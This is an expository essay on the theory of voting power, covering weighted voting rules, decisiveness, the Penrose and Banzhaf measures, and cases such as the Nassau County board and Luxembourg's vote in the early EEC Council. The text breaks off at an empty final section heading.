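# Voting power as the chance of being decisive, and why it differs from the share of votes

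## Votes, quotas and decisive voters

Voting power is the ability of a member of a committee, council, parliament or electorate to affect what that body decides. It is often far from proportional to the member's number of votes, so a member with twice the votes of another may not have twice the power. The theory of voting power, a small field that game theorists share with political scientists, lawyers and some philosophers, starts from this observation.

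In a hypothetical company, shareholder A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs at least 51 to pass. B and C cannot pass anything without A, because together they have only 50 votes. If A is in favour, support from either B or C is enough, since A and B have 99 votes and A and C have 51. B and C therefore have exactly the same influence on the outcome, even though B has 49 times as many votes.

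The company uses a weighted voting rule. Each voter has a weight (here, a number of votes), and a proposal passes if the weights of the yes voters add up to at least a fixed number, the quota. The usual shorthand puts the quota first and the weights after it, so this rule is written [51; 50, 49, 1].

A division is one complete pattern of yes and no votes by all the voters. Two voters can produce four divisions, three can produce eight, and every further voter doubles the number, so a council of 28 members has more than 268 million. Abstaining does not count as a separate choice here. Almost the whole literature makes that simplification, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, acknowledge, and it has a cost, because in many real bodies an abstention works differently from both a yes and a no. With three voters the full list of divisions is short:

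| A (50) | B (49) | C (1) | Yes votes | Outcome | Decisive voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | passes | A |
| yes | yes | no | 99 | passes | A, B |
| yes | no | yes | 51 | passes | A, C |
| yes | no | no | 50 | fails | B, C |
| no | yes | yes | 50 | fails | A |
| no | yes | no | 49 | fails | A |
| no | no | yes | 1 | fails | A |
| no | no | no | 0 | fails | none |

A voter is decisive in a division if that voter alone switching sides would change the outcome. Many authors write "pivotal" or "critical" for the same thing. In the second row, A and B vote yes and C votes no. If B switched, the yes votes would drop from 99 to 50 and the proposal would fail, so B is decisive. If C switched, the proposal would still pass, so C is not decisive. In the top row, B is not decisive, because A and C would still have 51 votes between them.

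Whether a voter is decisive depends only on how the others vote, so if two divisions differ only in that voter's vote, the voter is decisive in both or in neither. B is decisive exactly when A votes yes and C votes no, and C is decisive exactly when A votes yes and B votes no. A is decisive whenever at least one of the other two votes yes. The table shows that two voters can be decisive at once. In the bottom row, all three vote no and nobody is decisive, even though their votes alone defeated the proposal. Some of the more serious objections to measuring voting power this way start from divisions like this one.

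A winning coalition is any set of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. This rule has three: A with B, A with C, and all three voters together. Felsenthal and Machover dislike the term, which comes from game theory, and their objection is reasonable. "Coalition" suggests allies who have agreed to act together, but here it means only a set of people who vote yes. "Winning" can also mislead, because voters who defeat a proposal by voting no have won in the ordinary sense. The term is standard, though, and harmless once the reader knows what it means here.

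A belongs to every winning coalition, so A is a veto holder, meaning that nothing passes without A. But A is not a dictator, a voter whose own vote settles the outcome whatever the others do, because A's 50 votes are one short of the quota. If A bought one vote from B, the rule would become [51; 51, 48, 1]. A would then be a dictator, and B, even with 48 votes, and C would be dummies, meaning voters who are not decisive in any division.

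A voter can also become a dummy while everyone's weight stays the same. If the original quota is raised by one, to [52; 50, 49, 1], A and C together no longer have enough votes to pass a proposal. B then has a veto, as A does, and C is a dummy. If the quota is instead lowered to 50, A can pass a proposal alone but loses its veto, since B and C can now pass one without A. Quotas this low do exist; Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, mentions parliaments where less than a majority can set up a commission of inquiry.

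The same rule can also be written with different weights. [3; 2, 1, 1] has exactly the same winning coalitions as [51; 50, 49, 1], so the two give the same outcome in every division. Napel illustrates this with a council whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of the three can pass a proposal, so [2; 1, 1, 1] describes the council just as well. Napel explains that the smallest possible whole-number weights do not work in general as a measure of power, because with more than seven voters there may be several equally small lists of weights, and many important rules cannot be written with weights at all.

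### Rules that weights cannot express

Felsenthal and Machover define a decision rule as any way of sorting the possible divisions into those that pass a proposal and those that block it, subject to three conditions. The proposal passes if everyone votes yes, and it fails if everyone votes no. If it passes in some division, it still passes when one of the no voters switches to yes. Game theorists call such a rule a simple game. Every weighted rule meets these conditions, because the quota is above zero and no greater than the sum of the weights, and an extra yes voter never lowers the total.

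Some voting rules are stated without weights but are equivalent to weighted rules. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Napel shows that, ignoring abstentions (which matter a good deal in practice), this rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the other ten members a weight of 1, with a quota of 39. The permanent members together have 35 and need four more votes. Without one of them, the other fourteen members have only 38.

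Other rules cannot be expressed as weights and a quota. Suppose six voters are paired as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, and a proposal passes if both members of at least one pair vote yes. Voters 1 and 2 then form a winning coalition, and so do 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the rule had weights, each of these groups would have to reach the quota, so the six weights would add up to at least twice the quota. But voters 1, 3 and 5 include no complete pair, and neither do 2, 4 and 6. Both of these groups lose, so each falls short of the quota and the same six weights must add up to less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction. The example is slightly adapted from Napel, who also names real rules that have no weights: the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution, federal legislation in the United States (with its House, Senate, Vice-President and President) and the qualified majority rule of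 the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote.

The EU Council's voting rule cannot be expressed as a single list of weights with a quota. Such a rule can still be built by requiring a proposal to pass several weighted rules at once, and the smallest number of weighted rules needed is called its dimension. According to Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, the mathematician Alan Taylor remarked in 1995 that he knew of no real voting system of dimension 3 or higher. Kurz and Napel proved that the Council's current rule has a dimension of at least 7 and invited others to find the exact number. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, showed that it is 8 for the Council of 28 members with 2014 populations. They constructed eight weighted rules that jointly reproduce the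 Council's rule, which matches a lower bound that Kober and Weltge proved in 2021.

So a government in the Council has no single share of the votes to compare with its power. But the meaning of decisiveness is still clear, because a government is decisive if changing its vote alone would change the outcome. This is a considerable advantage of starting from decisiveness, whatever one thinks about B and C.

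### What a voter holds and what a voter can do

B's power could mean the 49 votes B holds and can perhaps sell, or it could mean what B can do with those votes when the company decides something. B has 49 times the power of C in the first sense, but the two have equal power in the second.

In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), the American lawyer John Banzhaf wrote that voting power is "simply the ability to affect decisions through the process of voting". He could cite *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, in which New York's highest court ruled on county boards whose members cast different numbers of votes. Following an earlier article of his, the court held that a legislator's voting power should be judged by the ability to affect whether a measure passes, not by the number or fraction of votes the legislator may cast. The court worried that a plan that appeared to distribute power by population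 could leave the smaller towns unable to affect any decision.

The case for Banzhaf's and the court's view rests on B and C being interchangeable. If their weights are swapped, so that the rule becomes [51; 50, 1, 49], every division has the same outcome as before. Anyone who still considers B more powerful has to point to something outside the rule. Other shareholders might defer to a large holding, or parties in a governing coalition might share out ministries in proportion to seats. Both are real possibilities, and the second is a matter for evidence. But they concern how people behave around a rule, and it is strange to call a difference in weight voting power if it never changes the outcome under that rule.

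Measuring a voter's power to change the outcome requires an assumption about how likely each division of the votes is, because B can change the outcome in some divisions but not in others. Banzhaf considered only the power that the rules themselves confer, now called a priori voting power, and ignored how people are inclined to vote. His example was a Republican in a solidly Democratic state, who has as much a priori power as any neighbour but very little hope of changing a result. Power calculated with information about likely votes is called a posteriori voting power. Much of the disagreement in the field comes from people being given one of these measures when they wanted the other.

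### A history of rediscovery

Luther Martin, who represented Maryland at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and then campaigned against the constitution it produced, is the first person known to have separated votes from power. In January 1788, in *Genuine Information V*, he argued that a large state would gain influence faster than it gained delegates, because its delegates would vote as a bloc, and he counted combinations of states to prove it. The political scientist William Riker later called this "the first power index", although Nicholas Miller points out in the encyclopedia entry *Martin Voting Power Index* that Martin never proposed a summary measure. Delegations did not vote as blocs, and people forgot the argument. The next attempt was in 1946, when Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist who was thinking about how nations should vote in a world assembly, measured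 power by the probability of being decisive. His work was forgotten too, and Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, suspect that the Cold War contributed to this by ending hopes of world government. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, warned that a voting system can hide a bias in power that its designers never intended, and most readers thought this work founded the subject. Shapley and Shubik approached it from game theory and, on Felsenthal and Machover's reading, treated power as a voter's expected share of a prize.

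Banzhaf reached nearly the same idea as Penrose in 1965, without knowing of him. The US Supreme Court had just required that each person's vote be worth as nearly as possible the same as anyone else's, and Banzhaf wanted to show that weighted voting was a poor way to comply. The political scientist Douglas Rae published a closely related quantity in 1969, apparently unaware of Banzhaf. The sociologist James Coleman, whose *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) became a book chapter in 1971, seems to have known neither man's work. Coleman distinguished a member's power to initiate action from the power to prevent it, and both from the power of the whole body to act. He also objected that most votes decide on a course of action, with no spoils to divide. In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as "a mere gimmick" and then proposed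 a measure of his own. Under Penrose's assumptions, Barry's measure is the same as Penrose's of 1946, which can be rescaled to give Banzhaf's index. Felsenthal and Machover, who recount this history, came across Penrose's work only in 1995, and admit that they too later repeated part of an analysis Coleman had published in 1973.

Mathematicians and computer scientists call the same quantity "influence". *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (2023) considers functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, and defines the influence of an input as the probability that flipping it changes the output. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) notes that this equals Banzhaf's value when every input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Felsenthal and Machover take the repeated reinventions as a sign of how natural and compelling Penrose's ideas are. That seems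 right about the idea of decisiveness, but the reinventions are weaker evidence for the particular numbers, because Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman all treated every division as equally likely, and a natural assumption may not be a good one.

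## Cases where votes and decisiveness come apart

The gap between votes and power is easiest to see when one voter holds a majority. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh imagines a council in which three parties have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the votes and a simple majority decides. Every coalition that includes the largest party wins, and no other coalition does. The largest party is therefore a dictator. The other two are dummies, because even together their 40 percent of the votes can neither pass a proposal nor stop one. New York's highest court gave the same warning in *Iannucci*, in a passage that Spatt (1993) quotes in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*. A legislator who casts 60 percent of the votes on behalf of 60 percent of the people appears to have a fair weight, but has all the voting power whenever a simple majority is enough.

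Under the rule [51; 49, 49, 2], no party has a majority, but any two parties together have at least the 51 votes needed to pass a proposal. Each party is therefore decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in four of the eight divisions, so the party with 2 votes has exactly as much power as a party with 49.

Like the small party, each large party matters only when the other two parties disagree.

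The 2021 Scottish Parliament election produced a similar result. The Scottish National Party won 64 of the 129 seats, one short of a majority. The Conservatives won 31, Labour 22, the Greens 8 and the Liberal Democrats 4. If each party votes as a bloc, the SNP can pass a proposal with any one of the others, while a majority without the SNP needs all four, who together have exactly 65 seats. Each of the four smaller parties is therefore decisive if the SNP votes yes and the other three vote no, or if the SNP votes no and the other three vote yes. So the Liberal Democrats, with 4 seats, had the same a priori power as the Conservatives, with 31. (The Presiding Officer votes only to break ties, which changes the arithmetic slightly, but the four parties still have equal power.) In practice the SNP made an agreement with the Greens for policy reasons, which this calculation leaves out.

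In an earlier Scottish Parliament, elected in 2007, the SNP had 47 seats, Labour 46, the Conservatives 17, the Liberal Democrats 16 and the Greens 2, and a majority was 65. In a worked example from Moravian University, the Greens have the same voting power as the Liberal Democrats. The Greens could tip the balance if the other yes votes came from the SNP and the Conservatives (64 seats), the SNP and the Liberal Democrats (63), or Labour and the Conservatives (63). The Liberal Democrats could also tip it in three situations, though not the same three. The Conservatives, with only one more seat than the Liberal Democrats, could tip it in five.

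### Luxembourg's vote

The six countries that founded the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes, a rule written as [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

Leaving Luxembourg aside, seven combinations of yes votes reach 12. The three large countries reach it by themselves, with Belgium, with the Netherlands, or with both. Each of the three pairs of large countries also reaches it with both Belgium and the Netherlands. For Luxembourg to be decisive, the other five countries would need exactly 11 yes votes between them, but their weights are all even, so their total can't be 11. According to Felsenthal and Machover's figures, France, Germany and Italy are each decisive in 20 of the 64 divisions, Belgium and the Netherlands in 12 each, and Luxembourg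 in none.

Luxembourg had almost 6 percent of the votes, half as many as Belgium, but under this rule it was a dummy on Commission proposals from 1958 to 1972, meaning that its vote could never be decisive. For measures that did not come from the Commission, Article 148 of the Treaty of Rome also required the 12 votes to come from at least four members, so Luxembourg could be decisive as the fourth member alongside the three large countries.

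### Nassau County, and a quota that textbooks get wrong

The best-known American case is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island, whose members cast different numbers of votes according to population. According to Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* and other textbooks, Banzhaf used the board to argue that weighted voting was unfair. Textbooks usually give the rule as [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. The weights belong, in order, to two supervisors from the town of Hempstead, one each from Oyster Bay and North Hempstead, and one each from the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove.

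With a quota of 58, any two of the three heaviest members can pass a proposal, since even the weakest such pair has 59 votes. One heavy member with all three light ones has at most 56, so the light members never affect the outcome, and the rule is the same as [2; 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. North Hempstead, one of the light members, is a dummy even though it has 21 votes and 213,225 inhabitants.

The arithmetic is correct, but the board's quota was 63, as recorded in Geiler (1968), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*. The county charter gave each town or city one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants, excluding aliens, and barred any of them from casting more than half of the board's total. After the 1960 census, Hempstead was due 72 of 125 votes, which exceeded the limit, so in January 1962 the county clerk cut its two supervisors from 36 votes each to 31. Following the county attorney's advice from 1937, the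 clerk left the total at 125 even though the members could now cast only 115, so a majority was 63. Gibson (1970), in the same case, put Hempstead's share at 49.6 percent, which is 62 votes out of 125 and confirms that the discarded votes still counted toward the total.

Raising the quota by five votes, to 63, leaves no member a dummy, so the claim that half the board was powerless is false for these years. The two Hempstead supervisors together have 62 votes, one too few, and now need one more member, who can be Glen Cove as well as Oyster Bay. If only one Hempstead supervisor joins Oyster Bay, they have 59 votes and need either North Hempstead or both cities. Of the 64 possible divisions, each Hempstead supervisor is decisive in 30, Oyster Bay in 22, North Hempstead in 14, and Long Beach and Glen Cove in 6 each. Votes are still a poor guide to power, because North Hempstead has more than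 ten times Glen Cove's votes but only a little over twice its power.

An older set of weights, [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1], also circulates. With its quota of 16, the last three members are again dummies, but the limit in the charter makes that quota doubtful too. Hempstead's 18 votes are 60 percent of the 30 listed. If they were within the limit, the full total must have been at least 36 and a majority at least 19, one more than Hempstead's two supervisors could cast together. With a quota of 19, none of the six members is a dummy.

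The limit on Hempstead's votes was the only thing that gave North Hempstead and the two cities any power. If Hempstead had kept its 72 votes, with the quota at 63, its two supervisors could have passed anything by agreeing, either of them could have passed anything with Oyster Bay, and those three members would have been dummies. The courts later struck down the limit because it underrepresented Hempstead's residents, who were 57 percent of the county.

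### Infinitely many weightings, eight rules

All these cases have the same cause. Weights affect voting power only by determining which coalitions win. Weights can vary continuously, but the set of winning coalitions changes only in jumps, when some coalition's total weight crosses the quota.

With three voters there are eight possible rules, not counting those that differ only by swapping the voters' names. They can be grouped by how many voters can pass a proposal alone. If all three can, there is only one rule. If exactly two can, there is again only one, since every coalition that contains neither of them loses. If only A can, there are two rules, depending on whether B and C can pass a proposal together. If nobody can, there are four, because the number of pairs that can win may be none, one, two or three. The last column of the table shows in how many of the eight possible divisions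 each voter is decisive.

| Rule | One way to write it | Smallest winning coalitions | A, B, C decisive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides alone | [1; 1, 0, 0] | A | 8, 0, 0 |
| A and B must agree | [2; 1, 1, 0] | AB | 4, 4, 0 |
| A or B is enough | [1; 1, 1, 0] | A; B | 4, 4, 0 |
| A and at least one other | [3; 2, 1, 1] | AB; AC | 6, 2, 2 |
| A alone, or B with C | [2; 2, 1, 1] | A; BC | 6, 2, 2 |
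| Any two | [2; 1, 1, 1] | AB; AC; BC | 4, 4, 4 |
| All three | [3; 1, 1, 1] | ABC | 2, 2, 2 |
| Any one | [1; 1, 1, 1] | A; B; C | 2, 2, 2 |

Every distribution of votes among three parties, at any quota, fits one of these rows. The company from the beginning, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, is in the row "A and at least one other". Abizadeh's council is in "A decides alone". The parties with 49, 49 and 2 votes and Napel's council of 48, 37 and 15 are in "any two".

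Under simple majority voting, three parties can divide power in only two ways, unless one of them has exactly half of the votes. If one party has more than half, it is a dictator and the other two are dummies. If every party has less than half, all three have equal power, because any two of them together have a majority. Apart from the case of exactly half, no weighting can give the largest party a moderate advantage. An election that moves the parties from 34, 33 and 33 percent to 49, 49 and 2 leaves their a priori power unchanged, while one that moves the largest from 49 to 51 percent gives it all the power.

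More voters allow more rules, 28 with four voters and 208 with five, so power can follow votes more closely. But any given number of voters allows only finitely many rules, while power can be divided in infinitely many ways. Napel points out that a rule would therefore produce exactly the distribution of power a designer wanted only by coincidence, so designers have to search for something close. When Livingston County, New York, set its supervisors' votes by the 2020 population, CGR's *Livingston County Weighted Voting* tested about a thousand combinations of weights.

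Nassau County's later history shows that votes can be a poor guide to this kind of jump. In 1972, after a court had found the old weights unconstitutional, the board adopted new ones of 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, with a quota of 71 for ordinary business. Pittoni (1972), in *Franklin v. Krause*, records the plaintiffs' complaint that this was only a "warmed over version" of the old plan. For majority votes, they were right. Hempstead's two supervisors, now with 70 votes together, were still one short and needed any one other member. One of them with Oyster Bay still needed North Hempstead or both cities. The new rule therefore had exactly the same winning coalitions as the old one, so every member was decisive in the same divisions.

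Ten years later, a single vote made a large difference between the two cities, though the earlier complete set of new weights had made none. *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (Neaher 1984) gives the 1982 rule as [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Long Beach had 7 votes and Glen Cove 6, but Long Beach was decisive three times as often. Glen Cove was decisive only when the other yes votes came from Hempstead's presiding supervisor, Oyster Bay and Long Beach, a total of 59. Long Beach was decisive in three cases: when the other yes votes came from the two Hempstead supervisors; from those two and Glen Cove; or from the presiding supervisor, Oyster Bay and Glen Cove.

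### Changing only the quota

A change of quota can redistribute power as much as a change of weights, and it attracts less attention. The Nassau board of 1972, for example, used two quotas with the same weights, 71 for ordinary measures and 92 for those that needed "two-thirds". The table adds an ordinary majority of the 130 votes, which would have been 66, and unanimity. Each entry is the number of divisions, out of 64, in which the member is decisive.

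| Quota | Hempstead (35), each | Oyster Bay (32) | North Hempstead (23) | Long Beach (3) | Glen Cove (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 71 | 30 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 92 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 130 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a quota of 66, any two of the three heaviest members can pass a measure and the rest are dummies, as textbooks report for the 1960s. The 1972 law guaranteed every town and city some voting power, which an ordinary majority would not have provided but a quota five votes higher did. The county executive, Ralph Caso, vetoed the plan and complained that it amounted to saying "that a majority is not a majority". His complaint was fair, but with these weights, North Hempstead would have had no voting power under an ordinary majority.

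With a quota of 92, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead have equal power, although Oyster Bay has 32 votes and North Hempstead has 23. The two Hempstead supervisors together have 70 votes and need at least one of these towns to win. One Hempstead supervisor alone needs both towns and one of the cities. Swapping the two towns therefore never changes whether a coalition wins. North Hempstead is also decisive more often at 92 than at 71, so a higher quota can make a particular member more powerful, even though it makes measures harder to pass. If the quota requires unanimity, the weights don't matter, because each member is decisive only when everyone else votes yes. This happens in two divisions, one for each way the member might vote.

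Luxembourg's position in 1958 was just as sensitive. With a quota of 11 instead of 12, a measure would have passed with the three large countries, or with two of them and any two of the small ones. With a quota of 13, it would have needed the three large countries and any one small one, or two large countries and all three small ones. Either change would have taken Luxembourg from no power to the same power as Belgium and the Netherlands, which each had twice its votes. It is hard to believe that anyone intended Luxembourg to have no power, and Felsenthal and Machover blame later oddities in its power mostly on blunders in allocating weights.

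### When power does follow votes

In large bodies, votes often measure power quite well, although examples with three or six voters may suggest that they never do. Penrose saw this connection in 1952 and sketched the result now called Penrose's limit theorem. The theorem concerns a weighted rule whose quota is half the total weight. As more voters are added and the existing ones keep their weights, the ratio of any two voters' power approaches the ratio of their weights, under certain conditions. A voter's power here is the proportion of all divisions in which that voter is decisive.

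A voter is decisive when the other yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than that voter's weight. The others' total must therefore fall within a range just below the quota that is two votes wide for a voter with weight 2 and four votes wide for a voter with weight 4. When there are many voters and every division into yes and no votes counts equally, the others' total follows a bell curve centred on half of their combined weight. With a quota of half, both ranges are near the top of the curve, where it is almost flat, so the voter with weight 4 is decisive about twice as often as the voter with weight 2.

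The gap has to be narrow compared with the spread of the curve, so the result can fail when a single voter keeps a large share of the total weight. Napel gives a clear example in which one voter always has 51 percent of the weight while a growing number of small voters divide the other 49 percent. That voter remains a dictator and the others remain dummies, however many there are.

The other voters' totals also have to be spread evenly enough that they don't systematically miss the values at which a voter is decisive. Napel gives the example of one voter with weight 1 and all the others with weight 2, under simple majority. With four voters the total weight is seven, any two of the heavier voters can pass a proposal, and the light voter is a dummy. With five voters the total is nine and any three voters can pass a proposal, so the light voter has the same power as everybody else. As more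 voters with weight 2 join, the ratio of the light voter's power to a heavy voter's keeps alternating between zero and one and never settles at one half. The sequence is contrived, as Napel says, but six governments came close to it in 1958. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the others' votes totaled exactly 11, and it never was, because their totals were always even.

The quota also affects whether power becomes proportional to weight as the number of voters grows. Under unanimity it never does, because all voters have equal power whatever their weights. At other quotas well above half, the gap lies on the slope of the curve, so the chance that the total falls in it is no longer proportional to its width. The Shapley–Shubik index, which counts orderings of voters instead of divisions, becomes proportional to weight at any quota short of unanimity, given similar conditions on the weights.

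Felsenthal and Machover found that Penrose's proof was faulty because the conditions he assumed are not enough to guarantee the result. Lindner and Machover proved special cases in 2004. In the version that Napel describes, every voter belongs to one of a fixed number of types, all voters of a type have the same weight, and each type keeps a definite share of the total weight as the body grows. These conditions rule out both the permanent 51 percent holder and the solitary light voter. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a council of any particular size, and each real body has to be checked separately.

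Napel reports that calculations for the EU Council, the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors and the US Electoral College broadly agree with the theorem. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy treated the states and the District of Columbia as 51 voters in the Electoral College and found that the big states had only slightly more power than their share of the electoral votes.

The same is true of the House of Representatives that worried Luther Martin. The first House was to have 65 members, so if each state's delegates had voted as a bloc, the rule would have been [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1]. Felsenthal and Machover found that each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its number of delegates, so Martin's worry was unfounded.

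For any one state, the other twelve can vote in 4,096 ways. Virginia, with 10 delegates, would have been decisive in 1,716 of them, Maryland, Martin's own state, with 6 delegates, in 968, and Delaware, with 1 delegate, in 160. Virginia had ten times Delaware's votes and 10.7 times its power, while Maryland had six times Delaware's votes and 6.05 times its power. Martin was right that the largest state would gain more than its share, but the excess was about 7 percent. Thirteen states of mixed sizes, odd and even, with none dominating, were enough to bring power close to votes, even though two of them had only one delegate each.

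## Power as the probability of being decisive

The case for measuring voting power by decisiveness has four steps:

1. Voting power is the ability to affect outcomes by voting.
2. A voter affects the outcome of a division only if changing that one vote would change the outcome.
3. The voting rule by itself gives no reason to think one division likelier than another.
4. A voter's power under the rule is therefore the share of all divisions in which that voter is decisive.

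Defining power as an ability is common outside the study of voting. The philosopher Peter Morriss defended this definition in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), and Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004) builds on his work. An ability exists whether or not anyone uses it, so a shareholder who could have blocked a merger but voted for it still had the power to block it.

Braham and Manfred Holler make this point against economists who want to build a voter's own preferences into the measure. Suppose that in the company with the rule [51; 50, 49, 1], A offers B a pittance for its support and will go to C if B refuses. B would accept because the alternative is getting nothing, and so would C if A approached it first. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén concluded from an example like this that the two smaller players are more or less powerless. Braham and Holler reply that this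 confuses what voters can do with what they would sensibly choose to do, since B can withhold its vote even though it would be foolish to. They are right about the meaning of ability, but the example also shows that an ability to affect outcomes may be worth very little in a negotiation.

Anyone who thinks of power as a share of the spoils rejects this definition. Others object that power is more than affecting outcomes, because it means getting people to do things. Braham answers that power over people is a special case of power over outcomes, because A has power over B only if A can bring about the outcome that B acts as A wishes.

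The claim that voters affect the outcome only when changing their vote would change it applies the usual test for making a difference, which is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed and see what happens. Philosophers reject this claim if they think that, when all three shareholders vote no, each helps to defeat the proposal even though none is decisive.

Treating all voting combinations as equally likely is a step based on the rule alone. The rule [51; 50, 49, 1] doesn't include any information about who tends to agree with whom, so someone who knows only the rule has no reason to expect B to side with A more often than with C. In 1965 Banzhaf counted voting combinations and said he assumed nothing about how likely each one was. But as Felsenthal and Machover point out, he then had no justification for giving them all the same weight. Some critics of this step deny that ignorance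 is a reason to treat possibilities as equally likely. Others see no use for a measure that leaves out what everyone knows about the voters.

The conclusion also needs the assumption, missing from the list, that people have more of an ability if they can exercise it in more of the circumstances they might face. This is a natural way to grade abilities. For example, a climber who can get up a wall in wind and rain as well as on a dry day is better than one who can climb it only when it is dry. But there are other ways to grade abilities, and this one ignores what is at stake, so being decisive about a car park counts as much as being decisive about a war.

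### Votes as a means to power

Morriss thought it was a mistake to reduce power to resources such as money, soldiers or votes, and he named this mistake the vehicle fallacy. The usual illustration is whisky, which can make people drunk because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle of this power, but it is not the power itself. Votes likewise enable B and C to affect decisions, but counting them is at best an indirect way of finding out how much each can affect. It would have worked well for the thirteen states in the first House of Representatives, but it fails completely in the company, where it would give B 49 times as much power as C.

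The political scientist Keith Dowding disagrees with Morriss about the fallacy. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), he argues that we can legitimately identify power with resources as long as we measure the resources relationally. The power of a sum of money, for instance, depends on how much money everyone else has. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify measuring power by the share of votes. A relational measure of B's 49 votes has to consider what they can achieve alongside A's 50 and C's 1 when the quota is 51, and they can achieve exactly what C's single vote can. Measuring votes relationally is therefore much the same as counting the divisions in which they are decisive.

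Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what people can do across a range of circumstances, from what he called ableness, which is what they can do in their actual circumstances. Banzhaf's Republican in a Democratic state has the ability to swing an election but almost no ableness. A priori voting power measures ability, and a posteriori voting power is closer to ableness.

### The Penrose measure

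The Penrose measure, written ψ (the Greek letter psi), is the probability that a voter is decisive when all divisions are equally likely. With n voters there are 2ⁿ divisions, so

ψ = (number of divisions in which the voter is decisive) / 2ⁿ.

The company has eight possible divisions. A is decisive in six of them, and B and C in two each, so ψ is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for each of the others. Many authors count only the divisions in which the voter is decisive and votes yes, then divide by half the total number of divisions. For A this also gives 3/4, because A's decisive divisions come in pairs that differ only in A's own vote. The three values add up to more than 1, in this case 5/4, because two shareholders can be decisive in the same division. Dividing each value by the total gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which is the Banzhaf index.

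In 1946, Penrose started from the idea that powerful voters are on the winning side more often than others, and he measured their power by how far their chance of winning exceeds one half. He then stated, without proof, that this excess is half the probability of being decisive.

The proof is short. Sort the divisions into pairs, so that the two divisions in each pair differ only in the vote of one voter, say B. If B is decisive in a pair, the proposal passes when B votes yes and fails when B votes no, so B gets its way both times. If B is not decisive, the outcome is the same in both divisions, and B gets its way in exactly one of them. B is therefore successful in all the divisions in which it is decisive and in half of the others. If r stands for the probability of success,

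r = ψ + ½(1 − ψ) = ½ + ½ψ.

Felsenthal and Machover call this Penrose's identity. It gives success rates of 7/8 for A and 5/8 each for B and C. Counting the eight divisions gives the same rates.

The half in the formula is the success that even a powerless voter has by luck. Luxembourg was a dummy under the main voting rule of 1958, yet Felsenthal and Machover find it on the successful side in 32 of the 64 divisions, compared with 38 for Belgium and 42 for France. These raw figures make Luxembourg look nearly as well placed as Belgium. Penrose's definition subtracts the half, and in 1952 he doubled what remained, without explaining why. The doubled version, 2r − 1, equals ψ and runs from 0 for a dummy to 1 for a dictator.

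Morriss found that the same quantity, ψ, can be interpreted as a price. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a council passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it fails. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about how the members are likely to vote. One member offers to sell the right to cast their vote on this occasion. Felsenthal and Machover prove that an outsider guided by expected winnings should pay up to ψ million pounds.

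In the company, a proposal passes in three of the eight possible divisions, so the outsider's expected loss before buying any votes is £250,000. If the outsider buys B's vote and casts it in favour, the proposal passes in two of the four remaining divisions, and the expected loss falls to zero. B's vote is therefore worth £250,000, and so is C's, which has the same effect. A's vote would raise the chance of passing to three in four and turn the expected loss into an expected gain of £500,000, so it is worth £750,000. A buyer who paid by the number of votes would pay B 49 times as much as C, even though their votes have the same effect.

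These prices apply to a single purchase. Once the outsider controls B's vote, C's is worth nothing, because the proposal then passes exactly when A supports it. For an outsider who already controls A's vote, B's is worth £500,000, because it makes the result certain. The prices also depend heavily on the outsider not knowing how the others will vote. Someone who learned that A was sure to vote no would pay nothing for B's vote. Despite this limit, the thought experiment gives ψ a meaning for people who have no interest in the theory of voting.

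*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) connects decisiveness with freedom of choice. It defines a person's menu as the set of outcomes that the person can bring about, given what everybody else does. In a vote on a single proposal, a decisive voter's menu has two outcomes, passing and failing, while any other voter's menu has only the outcome that will happen anyway. The expected number of outcomes on a voter's menu is therefore one plus the probability of being decisive, which is 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B and C.

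For a yes-or-no vote, this does little more than restate the definition of decisiveness. But menus also make sense when there are many possible outcomes, and Basteck and Lojkine prove a less obvious result for that case. They consider procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and assume that each person is equally likely to have any ranking of the outcomes, independently of everyone else. The expected size of a person's menu then equals the number of possible outcomes multiplied by the person's chance of getting their favourite. With only two outcomes, this becomes 1 + ψ = 2r, which is Penrose's identity again.

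### Powerful or lucky

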